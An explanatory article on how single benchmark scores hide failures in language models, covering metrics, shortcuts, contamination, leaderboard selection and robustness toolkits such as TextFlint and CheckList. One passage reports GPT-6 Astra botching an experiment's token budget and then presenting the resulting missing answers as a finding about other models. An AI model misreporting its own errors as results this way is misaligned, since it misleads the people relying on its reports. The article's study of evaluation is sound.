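# Why a single benchmark score can overstate what a language model can do, and how robustness test suites look for hidden failures

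## What a benchmark score is and what robustness means

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure the abilities of a language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text of its own. The result is usually a single number called the aggregate score, which is an average over the whole test set or over several benchmarks. Companies publish these scores when they release a model, and customers use them to choose between models. Robustness is how reliably a model keeps giving correct answers when its inputs change in ways it should be able to handle, such as a rewording or a typing mistake. A model can have a high aggregate score but little robustness, and researchers have built suites of extra tests to detect this.

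In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record 174 for Fable 5.2. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave these two models and four others tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

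Epoch had run a first round in October with the models of that month, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) described in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models each got 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new hire would get, and one attempt per task with no human help. The graders used a rubric listing what they would check in a colleague's work, and a model's score was the share of those items it met. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, required a score of 100% before handing over a task. No model reliably reached it, and they wrote that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work had a person submitted it.

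Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October, tied at 65% in the graders' scores, while GPT-6 Astra was ahead on the index, 169 to 166. Some of this difference may be noise, because the ranking rests on one attempt at each of eleven tasks, and a different choice of tasks could have broken the tie in either direction. The rubric also reflects one organization's taste. Still, a reader could not have learned from the index alone that both models' work met only about two-thirds of the rubric.

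### How a score is made

A test set consists of items. Each item pairs an input with a gold label, the answer that the test set counts as correct. Four tasks recur in the research on robustness:

- Named entity recognition: find the names in a text and give the type of each. In "Marie Curie moved to Paris", the gold labels are "Marie Curie", a person, and "Paris", a location.
- Natural language inference: decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. "A man is playing a guitar on stage" entails "A man is playing an instrument", contradicts "The stage is empty", and leaves "The man is famous" open.
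- Aspect-based sentiment analysis: identify the opinion about one particular feature. "The soup was superb but the waiter was rude" is positive about the soup and negative about the waiter.
- Reading comprehension: answer a question from a passage. Given "The bridge opened in 1932, nine years after work began", the answer to "When did the bridge open?" is "1932".

The simplest score is accuracy, the number of correct answers divided by the number of items. It works well for natural language inference, where every item has exactly one label. It is a poor measure of named entity recognition because most words in a text are not part of a name, so a program that marks no names still gets most words right.

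Researchers therefore score that task with F1, which combines two fractions. Precision is the share of the model's marks that are correct, and recall is the share of the true names that the model found. Suppose a text holds 10 names and a model marks 8 stretches of text, 6 of them correctly. Precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and recall is 6/10, or 0.60. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

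The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a model cannot get a high F1 by marking everything (perfect recall, low precision) or by marking only the one name it is sure of. In reading comprehension, testers often compute F1 from the words the model's answer shares with the gold answer, which gives partial credit for a nearly right phrase.

When a benchmark's items fall into classes, the score also depends on how the results for each class are combined. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes with equal weight, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Suppose two models classify 100 reviews, 90 positive and 10 negative. The first answers "positive" every time. The second finds 5 of the 10 negative reviews and mistakes 5 positive ones for negative. Both models are 90% accurate, but the first has a macro-F1 of about 0.47 and the second about 0.72.

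| Model | Accuracy | F1, positive | F1, negative | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "positive" | 90% | 0.95 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Finds half of the negatives | 90% | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

Accuracy puts the two level, although one of them has no ability to detect a complaint.

A leaderboard ranks models by such scores, and the larger ones also average scores across benchmarks. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, a page about a model that OpenAI released in December 2025, gives an index score of 155 and a rank of 44th out of 242 models, tied with eight others. On its release day, the model ranked 2nd of 151. Most of that fall reflects newer competitors, so a rank is a poor guide to what a model can do in absolute terms. The page also lists separate results, including 48% on chess puzzles and 32% on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath. Some results for rival models are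 missing, so two models' index scores may be based on different tests.

A total score can also hide the fact that two models rank in the opposite order on some of the benchmarks it combines. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave it 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. Combining results into one score makes most sense if ability and difficulty can be measured on a single scale, so that whatever is hard for one model is hard for the others too. Some benchmarks break that assumption by design. Their makers wanted items that people find easy and AI systems find hard, according to the forum post *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*.

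### What a score takes for granted

A benchmark score matters mainly as an estimate of how the model will do on questions that nobody has tried yet. Statisticians call training and test items "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d., when both are drawn at random from the same pool. Predicting performance in use requires the further assumption that later users' inputs come from that pool too.

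If all this holds, an accuracy of p on n items has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), so a score of 90% on 1,000 items has a 95% margin of error of about two points either way. But this margin covers only the chance variation from drawing these items rather than others from the same pool. A model might score 90% on carefully edited restaurant reviews and 70% on reviews that people typed on their phones, and the margin on the first score would give no indication of that drop.

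The first half of the assumption, that test items resemble training items, usually holds by construction, since dataset builders tend to collect everything at once and then split it. This is part of the problem, because a test set that shares the quirks of the training data cannot expose a model that relies on them. Gui, Wang and colleagues (2021) observed in *TextFlint*, a paper about a toolkit for robustness tests, that many models had beaten human scores under i.i.d. conditions but were still vulnerable to altered inputs. They also warned that repeated evaluation on the same held-out set makes the estimates too optimistic. If a team tries fifty versions of a model and keeps the one with the best test score, that score reflects luck as well as good design.

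The second half, that later use resembles the test, fails more visibly. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) points out that benchmark builders are pushed toward clean tasks with definite answers because they want tests they can run often and grade automatically. Even expensive attempts at realism may have this problem. OpenAI built its GDPval benchmark from job tasks with the help of hundreds of experts, and GPT-5.2 matched industry professionals on it soon after its release, while the economic effects of AI remained small. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since companies may be slow to adopt a tool that works well. Hong and colleagues add that developers sometimes train a model to do well on a particular benchmark. In their own trial, the models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that called for judgment.

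### Three things a score may estimate

The complaint that a benchmark "overestimates capability" is ambiguous, because people use the same 90% as an estimate of three different quantities.

One way to read a benchmark score is as a record of how a model performed on a particular test set. A score of 90% on 1,000 questions then means that 900 answers matched the gold labels. That score is too high only if somebody miscounted or the grading program accepted wrong answers. It would still be accurate if the model had memorized the answers.

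Another is dependable performance in use, or how often the model is right across the inputs people will give it, including misspellings, odd phrasings and rare cases. Anyone who plans to let a model work without a person checking each result needs to know this. A score overestimates it when the model's success depends on the wording or format the test happened to use. Being right most of the time may also not be enough for people to trust a model with a task. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their suite because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, but Epoch has only partly automated that step.

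The last quantity is the model's ceiling, the best it can do under some prompt. An ordinary benchmark score is more likely to underestimate the ceiling than overestimate it, because a tester typically tries one prompt, once. In Epoch AI's February trial, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article whose first draft had no graphs or links to sources. After two rounds of feedback, with about forty comments, the article had both, though it still had too many small errors to use. Careless settings can also push a score far below the ceiling. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set their token budget, the amount of text each could produce, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then reported the missing answers as a finding about what those models could do. Human testers can make the same mistake. A score can overestimate the ceiling only when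 the right answers came from something other than the ability being tested, such as memory of the test or a lucky guess.

Much of the disagreement about brittle models comes from confusing the last two quantities. Suppose a model solves a problem in clean text but fails when one word has a typo. It can solve the problem, but nobody should rely on it to do so. A company automating its customer service cares most about the failure. A red-teamer, someone who probes a model for dangerous abilities, may need only one success to conclude that the model has such an ability. Robustness tests mostly measure dependability, so a bad result does not by itself show that an ability is missing.

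Epoch's trial on its own work also measures something close to dependability, since the models had one attempt and no help. But its tasks, grading and working conditions all differed from those of the benchmarks behind the index, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the models' shortfall comes from brittleness and how much from the differences between office work and benchmark questions. Robustness tests are narrower because they keep the task fixed and change one thing about the input.

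### Transformations, slices and attacks

For the earlier restaurant review, "The soup was superb but the waiter was rude", the question is what the writer thought of the soup, and the gold label is "positive".

A transformation is a rule that turns a test item into a new one whose correct answer is known. A rule that adds typing errors might produce "The soup was suprb but the waiter was rude". This transformation is label-preserving because the correct answer is still "positive". It is also universal, meaning that it suits most tasks, because typing errors can occur in almost any text. A different rule replaces the opinion word to give "The soup was awful but the waiter was rude". This transformation is label-changing because the correct answer is now "negative", and task-specific because it only makes sense where the task is to judge an opinion about the soup. A model that still answers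 "positive" has failed. Robustness therefore means staying correct, even when that requires a different answer. A flip is a change in the model's answer from correct to incorrect, or the reverse, when someone rewords a question without changing its correct answer.

A slice is a subset of test items that share a property. The tester leaves their wording unchanged and computes the score on that subset alone. The soup review could belong to a slice of reviews that praise one thing and criticize another, where a model that only detects the overall mood of a sentence will do badly. Gui and colleagues call a slice a subpopulation, and their ready-made examples include the longest 20% of the texts. ExplainaBoard, a leaderboard tool that breaks results down by such groups, uses the word "bucket". Slices require no new data, but they are small, which makes their scores less precise. At 90% accuracy,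 the two-point margin of error on 1,000 items grows to about four points on a slice of 200.

An adversarial attack is a search for an altered input that makes one particular model fail, guided by that model's own outputs. An attacker might replace "superb" with "excellent", "splendid" and "exquisite" in turn, check the probability the model assigns to "positive", and keep the word that lowers it most. The attacker then moves on to "soup", tries "broth", and continues until the model's answer changes or the allowed edits run out. The result might be "The broth was exquisite but the waiter was rude", which any reader would understand the same way as the original. Another model might still classify that sentence correctly, because the search used only the first model's outputs.

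TextFlint distinguishes transformations, which never query the model under test, from attacks, which need its prediction scores. A tester can apply a transformation once and give the same new items to fifty models, so the results are comparable. An attack has to start afresh for each model, and one that depends on prediction scores will not run against a commercial system that returns only text. Attack success rates also mean something different from scores on transformed items. If an attack succeeds on nine items out of ten, then almost every item has some harmless-looking variant that makes the model fail, but the rate does not measure how often ordinary users would type one of those variants.

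## How one average hides failures

### Weights

A model's accuracy on a whole test set is the sum of its accuracies on the slices, each multiplied by that slice's share of the items. Take a test with 900 common items and 100 rare ones. A model gets 96% of the common items right, which is 864, and 40% of the rare ones, which is 40. Its aggregate score is:

0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 40% = 90.4%

The weights of 0.9 and 0.1 depend on how the test was collected, and users may send a different mix. If rare cases make up a fraction r of real use, the same model's accuracy on that use is 96 − 56r percent, which is 68% when r = 0.5.

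Readers can also infer very little about the rare slice from the total. A score of 90.4% on this test is consistent with any accuracy on the rare items from 4% to 100%. The low end is possible because a model with all 900 common items right needs only four more correct answers to reach 904. Improvements are hard to spot too, since raising accuracy on the rare slice from 40% to 60% would add two points to the total, about as much as the margin of error on 1,000 items.

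*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes a real system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but was wrong on 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. The system would have scored much higher on a test made up entirely of light-skinned faces. The problem also affects benchmarks that combine different tasks. The leaderboard for BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, averages scores across tasks, and a plain average gives sports understanding as much weight as causal reasoning.

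An average score is the right measure when its weights match the intended use and all errors are equally serious. But some errors are often more serious than others. Burnell and colleagues cite an AI system that beat six radiologists overall at breast cancer screening but missed several cancers that all six had found. A hospital would want to know about those cases even if they hardly affected the average. Scores for slices of a test can reveal such failures, but they are less precise than the average, and an analyst who checks fifty slices will probably find a bad one by chance. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend choosing the important features in advance and correcting for the number of comparisons.

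### Shortcuts

Reweighting only helps if the test contains enough of the items that the model gets wrong. Sometimes it contains very few, because the training and test data share a shortcut, a surface cue that predicts the correct label. A model that has learned the cue scores well on both, even if it lacks the ability the test is meant to measure.

The classic evidence comes from natural language inference. To build large datasets for this task, researchers showed crowd workers a sentence, the premise, and asked them to write three more, called hypotheses: one that must be true given the premise, one that might be true, and one that cannot be true. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-counting classifier that was given only the hypotheses. It labeled 67% of the items correctly in a dataset called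 SNLI, where always picking the most common label gives 34%. On MNLI, a later dataset with more varied text, it scored 52–54%, against a baseline of 35%.

The cues came from the workers' habits. Workers could quickly contradict a sentence by adding "no" or "nobody", write one that must be true by replacing "dog" with "animal", or write one that was plausible but unproven by adding a purpose. The instructions probably encouraged some of this, since the sample answer for SNLI was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" were both among the strongest cues for entailment.

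Gururangan and colleagues then split the test items into those that the premise-blind classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). The best of three full models scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The hard items may also be harder for other reasons. Still, 72.7% is far above chance, so this model was doing more than spotting cues.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) raised this objection in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. A classifier that never sees the premise has to use cues, but its success does not prove that a model given both sentences does the same. They took items that such a classifier had labelled correctly and edited the context so that the right answer changed. Models given both sentences could still use the context, even when a strong cue pointed to the original answer.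 *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets and found that some models trained on full inputs did rely on the partial cue, depending on the task and dataset.

A more direct approach is to write items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, did this with a test set called HANS. They suspected that models had learned three rules of thumb, all of which predict entailment:

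- Lexical overlap: the premise entails any sentence built from its own words.
- Subsequence: it entails any unbroken stretch of its words.
- Constituent: it entails any complete grammatical unit inside it.

MNLI's training examples favor these rules. For the overlap rule, 2,158 examples support it and only 261 contradict it. For each rule, McCoy and colleagues generated 5,000 sentence pairs where the rule gives the right answer and 5,000 where it does not. They then trained BERT, one of the strongest language models of the time, on MNLI and tested it. It scored 84% on MNLI's own test.

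| Rule | Example where the rule fails | BERT when the rule is right | BERT when the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors" | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | "The judges heard the actors resigned" does not entail "The judges heard the actors" | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" does not entail "The actor slept" | 98% | 16% |

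Guessing would give 50% in every cell. BERT was answering "entailment" almost every time. Crowd workers also found HANS difficult, averaging 76%, but they were almost equally accurate on both kinds of item. Three linguists averaged 97%.

McCoy and colleagues also retrained BERT with 30,000 extra HANS-style examples, equal to about 8% of the original training set. Its HANS accuracy rose to 100% in all six groups, while its MNLI score went from 84.1% to 84.4%. The original and retrained models were only 0.3 points apart on the benchmark, even though they behaved in opposite ways on thousands of simple sentences. The perfect HANS scores somewhat overstate the improvement, because BERT still failed on some sentence types when the extra examples left them out.

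Newer models do much better on HANS. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with no task-specific training, and it scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI. Their own BERT models scored 52% and 84%. Crowd workers also find HANS harder than MNLI, so GPT-4o's nine-point gap doesn't have to come from a shortcut. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on finding shortcuts automatically, reports that a BERT model still scored only 9.5% on the HANS items where the overlap rule fails, despite scoring 84.6% on MNLI.

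Shortcuts have not disappeared, though. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026), Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted every noun from the test items and measured how much above-chance accuracy eight language models kept. Chance on a three-way task is 33%, so a model that falls from 90% to 62% keeps about half. On MNLI, the models that answered directly kept 36–70%, although people often can't label such sentences. On ANLI, whose writers had to write hypotheses that fooled strong models, the same models kept 14–29%. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept similar amounts on both datasets.

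The two researchers also built new items from text published after 1 September 2026, so that none of the models could have seen them. Some items followed the MNLI instructions, and others avoided the best-known cues. With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style items (50–75%) than on the cue-free ones (37–57%). When only nouns and verbs remained, which removed words like "not" and "never", all seven models tested kept more of their accuracy on the cue-free items. Yet every model scored 93–98% on the unaltered cue-free items. These models use cues when they can but also do well without them, so we can't tell from a high MNLI score whether a model relied on cues. The new set is small, and language models wrote its hypotheses. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found telltale cues in model-written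 items too.

On hard science problems, a model can take a shortcut in its method and still get the right answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for correct answers reached by guessing, numerical search or partial enumeration instead of a derivation. Across eleven models, these made up 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers counted as correct. When the researchers gave three of the strongest models a strict prompt to avoid such methods, with the option of declining to answer, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but the share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%.

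Those percentages are uncertain because a panel of AI models did the judging, and it agreed with human experts about 75% of the time. Ren and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because the panel's misses outnumbered its false alarms, but it still flagged 17% of the solutions that experts considered sound. At the low end of the range, many of the flagged answers could be false alarms. The definition of a shortcut is also debatable. In one of their examples, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It estimated the sixth root, tested the numbers nearby and multiplied candidates until one set matched. The match is conclusive because a number has only one prime factorization. That would satisfy a user who wanted the primes, but perhaps not an examiner testing number theory.

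### Contamination, selection and reuse

Developers can also raise a score through their access to the test. Their training data may contain test items, which is called contamination. They may submit many versions of a model and publish only the best result. They may also reuse the same test set so often that their design choices come to fit it.

The cleanest way to check for contamination is to write a new test of the same kind. GSM8k is a public set of school arithmetic problems. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k. Human annotators wrote all of them without help from a language model. To check that the two sets matched, the researchers asked other annotators to pick the one new problem out of five. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared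 with 20% expected from guessing. Under a time limit, people solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones.

Some models did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8k, by as much as 8%, and nearly every version in the Phi and Mistral families showed a drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorized it. The leading models of 2024 showed almost no drop. Even in the models that did worse, memorization explained only a small part of the score. Phi-2 lost 6% and still solved more than half of the new problems.

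More recent evidence also suggests that contamination plays a small role, though it covers only language inference. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training data of OLMo, a family of open models, for the premises of their test items. If memory had helped the models cope with damaged text, items whose premises were in the training data should have lost less accuracy. Seven of 80 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found virtually no inflation from contamination in two models that they trained themselves. Both searches looked for exact runs of words, so they would have missed a paraphrased copy of a benchmark, and nobody outside the companies can run such a search on a closed model.

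Tests for memorization can also overstate it. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis first asked a model to fill in a masked word on sentence-pair tasks, it succeeded 43–70% of the time, mostly by copying from the other sentence in the pair. When they masked only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate dropped to 23–35%.

Selective publication is easier to document. Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard where users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many versions privately and withdraw scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would still be about two standard deviations above their true level. Real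 variants also differ in quality, but a reader who sees only the best score can't tell how much of it comes from quality and how much from chance.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. In their experiment, increasing the share of arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test set drawn from arena prompts. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. Their complaint that large rivals get better treatment therefore deserves some caution, though the private variants are documented.

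Repeated use of a test set seems to do less damage than Gui and colleagues feared. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website that divides each test set into two parts. Contestants see their score on the public part after every submission, but see their score on the private part only at the end. If they had been fitting their models to the public part, their private scores would have been lower than their public ones. The gap was typically under one percentage point of accuracy, even among the top submissions. The busiest competition scored by accuracy had 35,247 submissions, and the public and private scores were still almost equal.

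This is good evidence against the fear that reuse alone ruins a benchmark. It doesn't apply to contamination, because Kaggle's contestants never had the answers to the test items, whereas anyone can download a public benchmark with its answers. Test size also matters. The busiest competition had about 249,000 public items, and one of the few outliers had 90.

### One wording per question

A benchmark normally asks each question in only one wording and format, so it can give the same score to two models that differ in reliability. For example, one model might answer the same 90% of questions correctly however they are phrased and always fail the rest, while another might fail on one wording in ten of any question. Both would score 90%. If a tester asked every question in five different wordings, the first model would get all five right on 90% of the questions. The second would do so on only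 about 59% (0.9 to the fifth power), assuming that its failures are independent.

A shared format can also bias the results on every item in the same direction, and adding more items does not average that out. When Zhang and colleagues tested models on GSM1k, their software's default settings cut answers off after 256 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. Some models had not finished their reasoning by then, so the researchers raised the limit to 1,000. Using the same settings for every model makes a comparison fairer, but a format can still suit one model better than another.

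### Publishing the answers item by item

In a 2023 *Science* article, Burnell and colleagues proposed that researchers break results down by features that might affect performance, design benchmarks that vary those features systematically, and publish the result for every test item along with information about it. A hospital or bank could then use these records to reweight a test to match its own cases. In VentureBeat's *Rethinking AI benchmarks*, Burnell gave the example of a report that put ChatGPT in the 90th percentile on the bar exam without identifying the questions it had failed. If those questions come up often in legal work, the percentile is a poor reason to trust ChatGPT with that work.

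Burnell and colleagues wrote that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their evaluation results at the time. That figure came from a 2018 survey, so it predates today's language models. They named one good example, the HELM benchmark, whose makers released item-level results for many models.

Laboratories still do not seem to publish item-level results as standard practice. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* attributes the failings of current evaluations to "a misplaced focus on aggregate model scores". To show that releasing item-level data is feasible, the researchers assembled OpenEval, an archive of 10 million responses to 155,000 items from widely used benchmarks. Researchers outside companies also publish only averages in some cases. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, whose paper is about what a benchmark score conceals, released their code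 but only aggregate results.

A good reason to withhold some of this is that a published question can end up in the next model's training data. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private for that reason, and promised to release it when three open-source models of different lineages had reached 95% or in June 2025, whichever came first. A laboratory with a secret test could still publish each item's type and whether its model passed, without printing the question.

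## How TextFlint turns one test set into many

An item-by-item record covers only the inputs in the test. To learn how a model handles a misspelled review, or one with the opinion reversed, someone has to write those reviews and work out the correct answer for each. Around 2020, several research groups wrote software to do this in bulk.

### The tools before it

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed a practice from software engineering: check a program by its inputs and outputs, without looking inside. With their tool, CheckList, a tester fills in a grid. Each row is an ability, such as handling negation, and each column is one of three types of test:

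- A minimum functionality test is a batch of simple sentences that check one behavior. A template with slots for a negation, a positive verb and a thing produces "I didn't love the food" and many sentences like it. Google's commercial sentiment service got 76% of them wrong.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline. Google's service failed on 21% of these.
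- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction, if at all. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive, but Google's rating rose noticeably in 35% of such cases.

The last two types only compare the model's outputs before and after the change, so they need no gold labels, and a company can run them on its own unlabeled text. But a model that gives the same wrong answer twice still passes an invariance test. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

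The problem with adversarial attacks was instead that every research group published its own code. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) rebuilt 16 published attacks in one library by splitting each into four parts. A goal defines success, such as a change in the predicted class. A transformation proposes edits, constraints rule out unfair ones, and a search method picks among the rest by querying the model. In one example, changing "Perfect performance by the actor" to "Spotless performance by the actor" changed a classifier's output from 99% positive to 100% negative.

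By then a tester who wanted a broad evaluation had to glue several tools together. Goel, Rajani and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Gym*, put four kinds of evaluation into one toolkit:

- slices, such as film reviews of fewer than 50 words
- transformations, such as replacing words with synonyms
- attacks, such as adding "aaaabbbb" to the end of a review to make the model misclassify it
- evaluation sets, such as new reviews in the style of a newspaper columnist

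They tried it for three hours with a member of the Salesforce team that built a commercial sentiment model. Out of 172 slices, they found 12 on which performance dropped, by up to 18%. With that many slices, some of those drops could be due to chance.

Gui and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai released TextFlint the same year. They argued that existing tools covered only parts of robustness and that general-purpose edits often miss weaknesses specific to a task. They designed transformations for each of 12 tasks, drawing on linguistics, and had people rate the output. TextFlint also produces a report that groups a model's failures by linguistic category.

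The claim to novelty is a little strong, because CheckList already had tests that suit only one task. For programs that detect duplicate questions, it took two questions about the population of England and changed "England" to "Turkey" in one of them, so that they were no longer duplicates. TextFlint added a stock of such edits for a dozen tasks, so testers did not have to invent their own.

### One review's path through the program

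Suppose a test set contains the review "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries", and the task is to judge what the writer thought of the burgers. The gold label is "positive".

The review enters through the input layer. A tester supplies the dataset and a configuration file specifying the task and the edits. If the tester wants TextFlint to run the model, a wrapper called FlintModel connects the two, whatever software the model was written in. TextFlint breaks the review into standard fields, splits the text into words, and tags each word's part of speech. Later steps need this information, for example to find the adjective that describes the burgers.

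The generation layer runs three modules in parallel. The transformation module produces new versions of the review, such as "Tatsy burgers, and cripsy fries". The slice module checks whether the review belongs to a chosen subset, and the attack module searches for an edit that makes the model fail. TextFlint saves every new item with its original.

Some reviews can't go through every transformation, because a rule that reverses an opinion needs an opinion word to change. For their restaurant tests, Gui and colleagues selected 847 items with obvious opinion words. Only 582 of those produced a version with the other features reversed, since a review that mentions only the burgers has no other feature to reverse. The scores before and after each transformation come from the same items, so they can be compared directly.

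A component called the validator then checks the new text with five measures, and TextFlint can use them to filter out bad items:

- Perplexity: how improbable the text is according to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Garbled sentences usually have high perplexity.
- Word replacement ratio: the share of words that differ from the original.
- Edit distance: the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other.
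- Semantic similarity: how close the two texts are in meaning, according to a program called the Universal Sentence Encoder.
- BLEU: a score from machine translation that counts the short runs of words two texts share.

Four of these five measures score how close the edited text is to the original, which is a good sign only if the edit was supposed to keep the meaning. Changing the review to "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries" replaces two words out of five, and so does misspelling "tasty" and "crispy", although only the first edit changes the meaning. None of the five checks whether the new gold label is right, so an item could pass them all even if a rule picked a poor antonym and left the opinion unclear.

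Finally, the report layer compares the model's scores on the original and altered items. It draws charts for each linguistic category and each transformation, and exports them as a PDF or LaTeX file. Developers can use the charts to find ways to improve a model. For example, BERT, the language model that failed McCoy and colleagues' overlap tests, did badly at finding names in text with typing and scanning errors, so Gui and colleagues suggested running a spelling corrector on the text first. They used TextFlint to generate 6,903 new datasets from 24 well-known ones.

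### Blind edits and guided ones

A transformation follows a fixed rule, so it never needs to query the model under test. Some transformations use a different language model to write the new text. MLMSuggestion hides part of a sentence and has a language model fill the gap, and BackTrans translates the text into another language and back. The tester chooses these helper models in advance, so the altered test set can be finished before the model under test exists.

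Attacks do need those queries to guide their search. TextFlint's 16 attack recipes come from TextAttack. One of the best known, TextFooler, ranks the words of a sentence by how much the model's prediction depends on them, then tries substitutes for the most important words first. Some search methods query the model on the same text so often that Morris and colleagues made one five times faster just by storing the model's earlier outputs.

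A model's accuracy under attack depends heavily on how freely the search can change a sentence. Morris and colleagues attacked a small sentiment classifier that was 77% accurate on ordinary sentences. An attack that could only make typing errors in a limited number of words reduced its accuracy to 59%. TextFooler, which swaps whole words for near-synonyms, reduced it to 2%. Both lower figures are for sentences chosen to defeat this classifier.

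### Eighty transformations

TextFlint has 20 universal transformations and 60 task-specific ones. Gui and colleagues group most of them under four levels of language: word form, how words relate in meaning, sentence structure, and the conventions of conversation. Many of their examples use "NLP", short for natural language processing.

| Level | Transformation | What it does | Tasks | Correct answer |
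|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word form | Typos | "Ireland" becomes "Irland" | Most | Stays the same |
| Word form | Contraction | "will not" becomes "won't" | All | Stays the same |
| Word form | SwapLonger | "NLP" becomes "Natural Language Processing" | Named entity recognition | Same type, but the name to mark is longer |
| Word meaning | SwapSyn | "He loves NLP" becomes "He likes NLP" | Most | Stays the same |
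| Word meaning | SwapNum | "3 sisters" becomes "2 sisters" | Several | Depends on the task |
| Word meaning | Add/RmvNeg | "John lives in Ireland" becomes "John doesn't live in Ireland" | Several | Depends on the task |
| Sentence structure | InsertAdv | Adds an adverb before the verb | Most | Stays the same |
| Sentence structure | DoubleDenial | "I love NLP" becomes "I don't hate NLP" | Sentiment analysis | Stays the same |
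| Sentence structure | RevTgt | "Tasty burgers" becomes "Terrible burgers" | Aspect-based sentiment analysis | Changes |
| Conversation | TwitterType | Adds a username and a link, as in a tweet | Most | Stays the same |
| Conversation | AddSum | Adds a summary of a film that the review mentions | Sentiment analysis | Stays the same |
| Conversation | AddSentDiverse | Adds a distracting sentence to the passage | Reading comprehension | Stays the same |

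The conversation level comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who described maxims that speakers normally follow: give the right amount of information, be truthful, be relevant and be clear. People often break these maxims and still understand each other, and the transformations imitate this. AddSum adds more information than necessary, TwitterType adds irrelevant clutter, and another transformation makes text less clear by adding or removing punctuation.

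Whether a transformation preserves the label often depends on the task. Changing "John lives in Ireland" to "John doesn't live in Ireland" reverses the meaning, but "John" is still a person and "Ireland" is still a place, so the gold labels for named entity recognition don't change. In natural language inference, the same edit could turn an entailed sentence into a contradiction. Replacing a word with its antonym likewise preserves part-of-speech tags, but the language inference version of SwapAnt does this to create contradictions.

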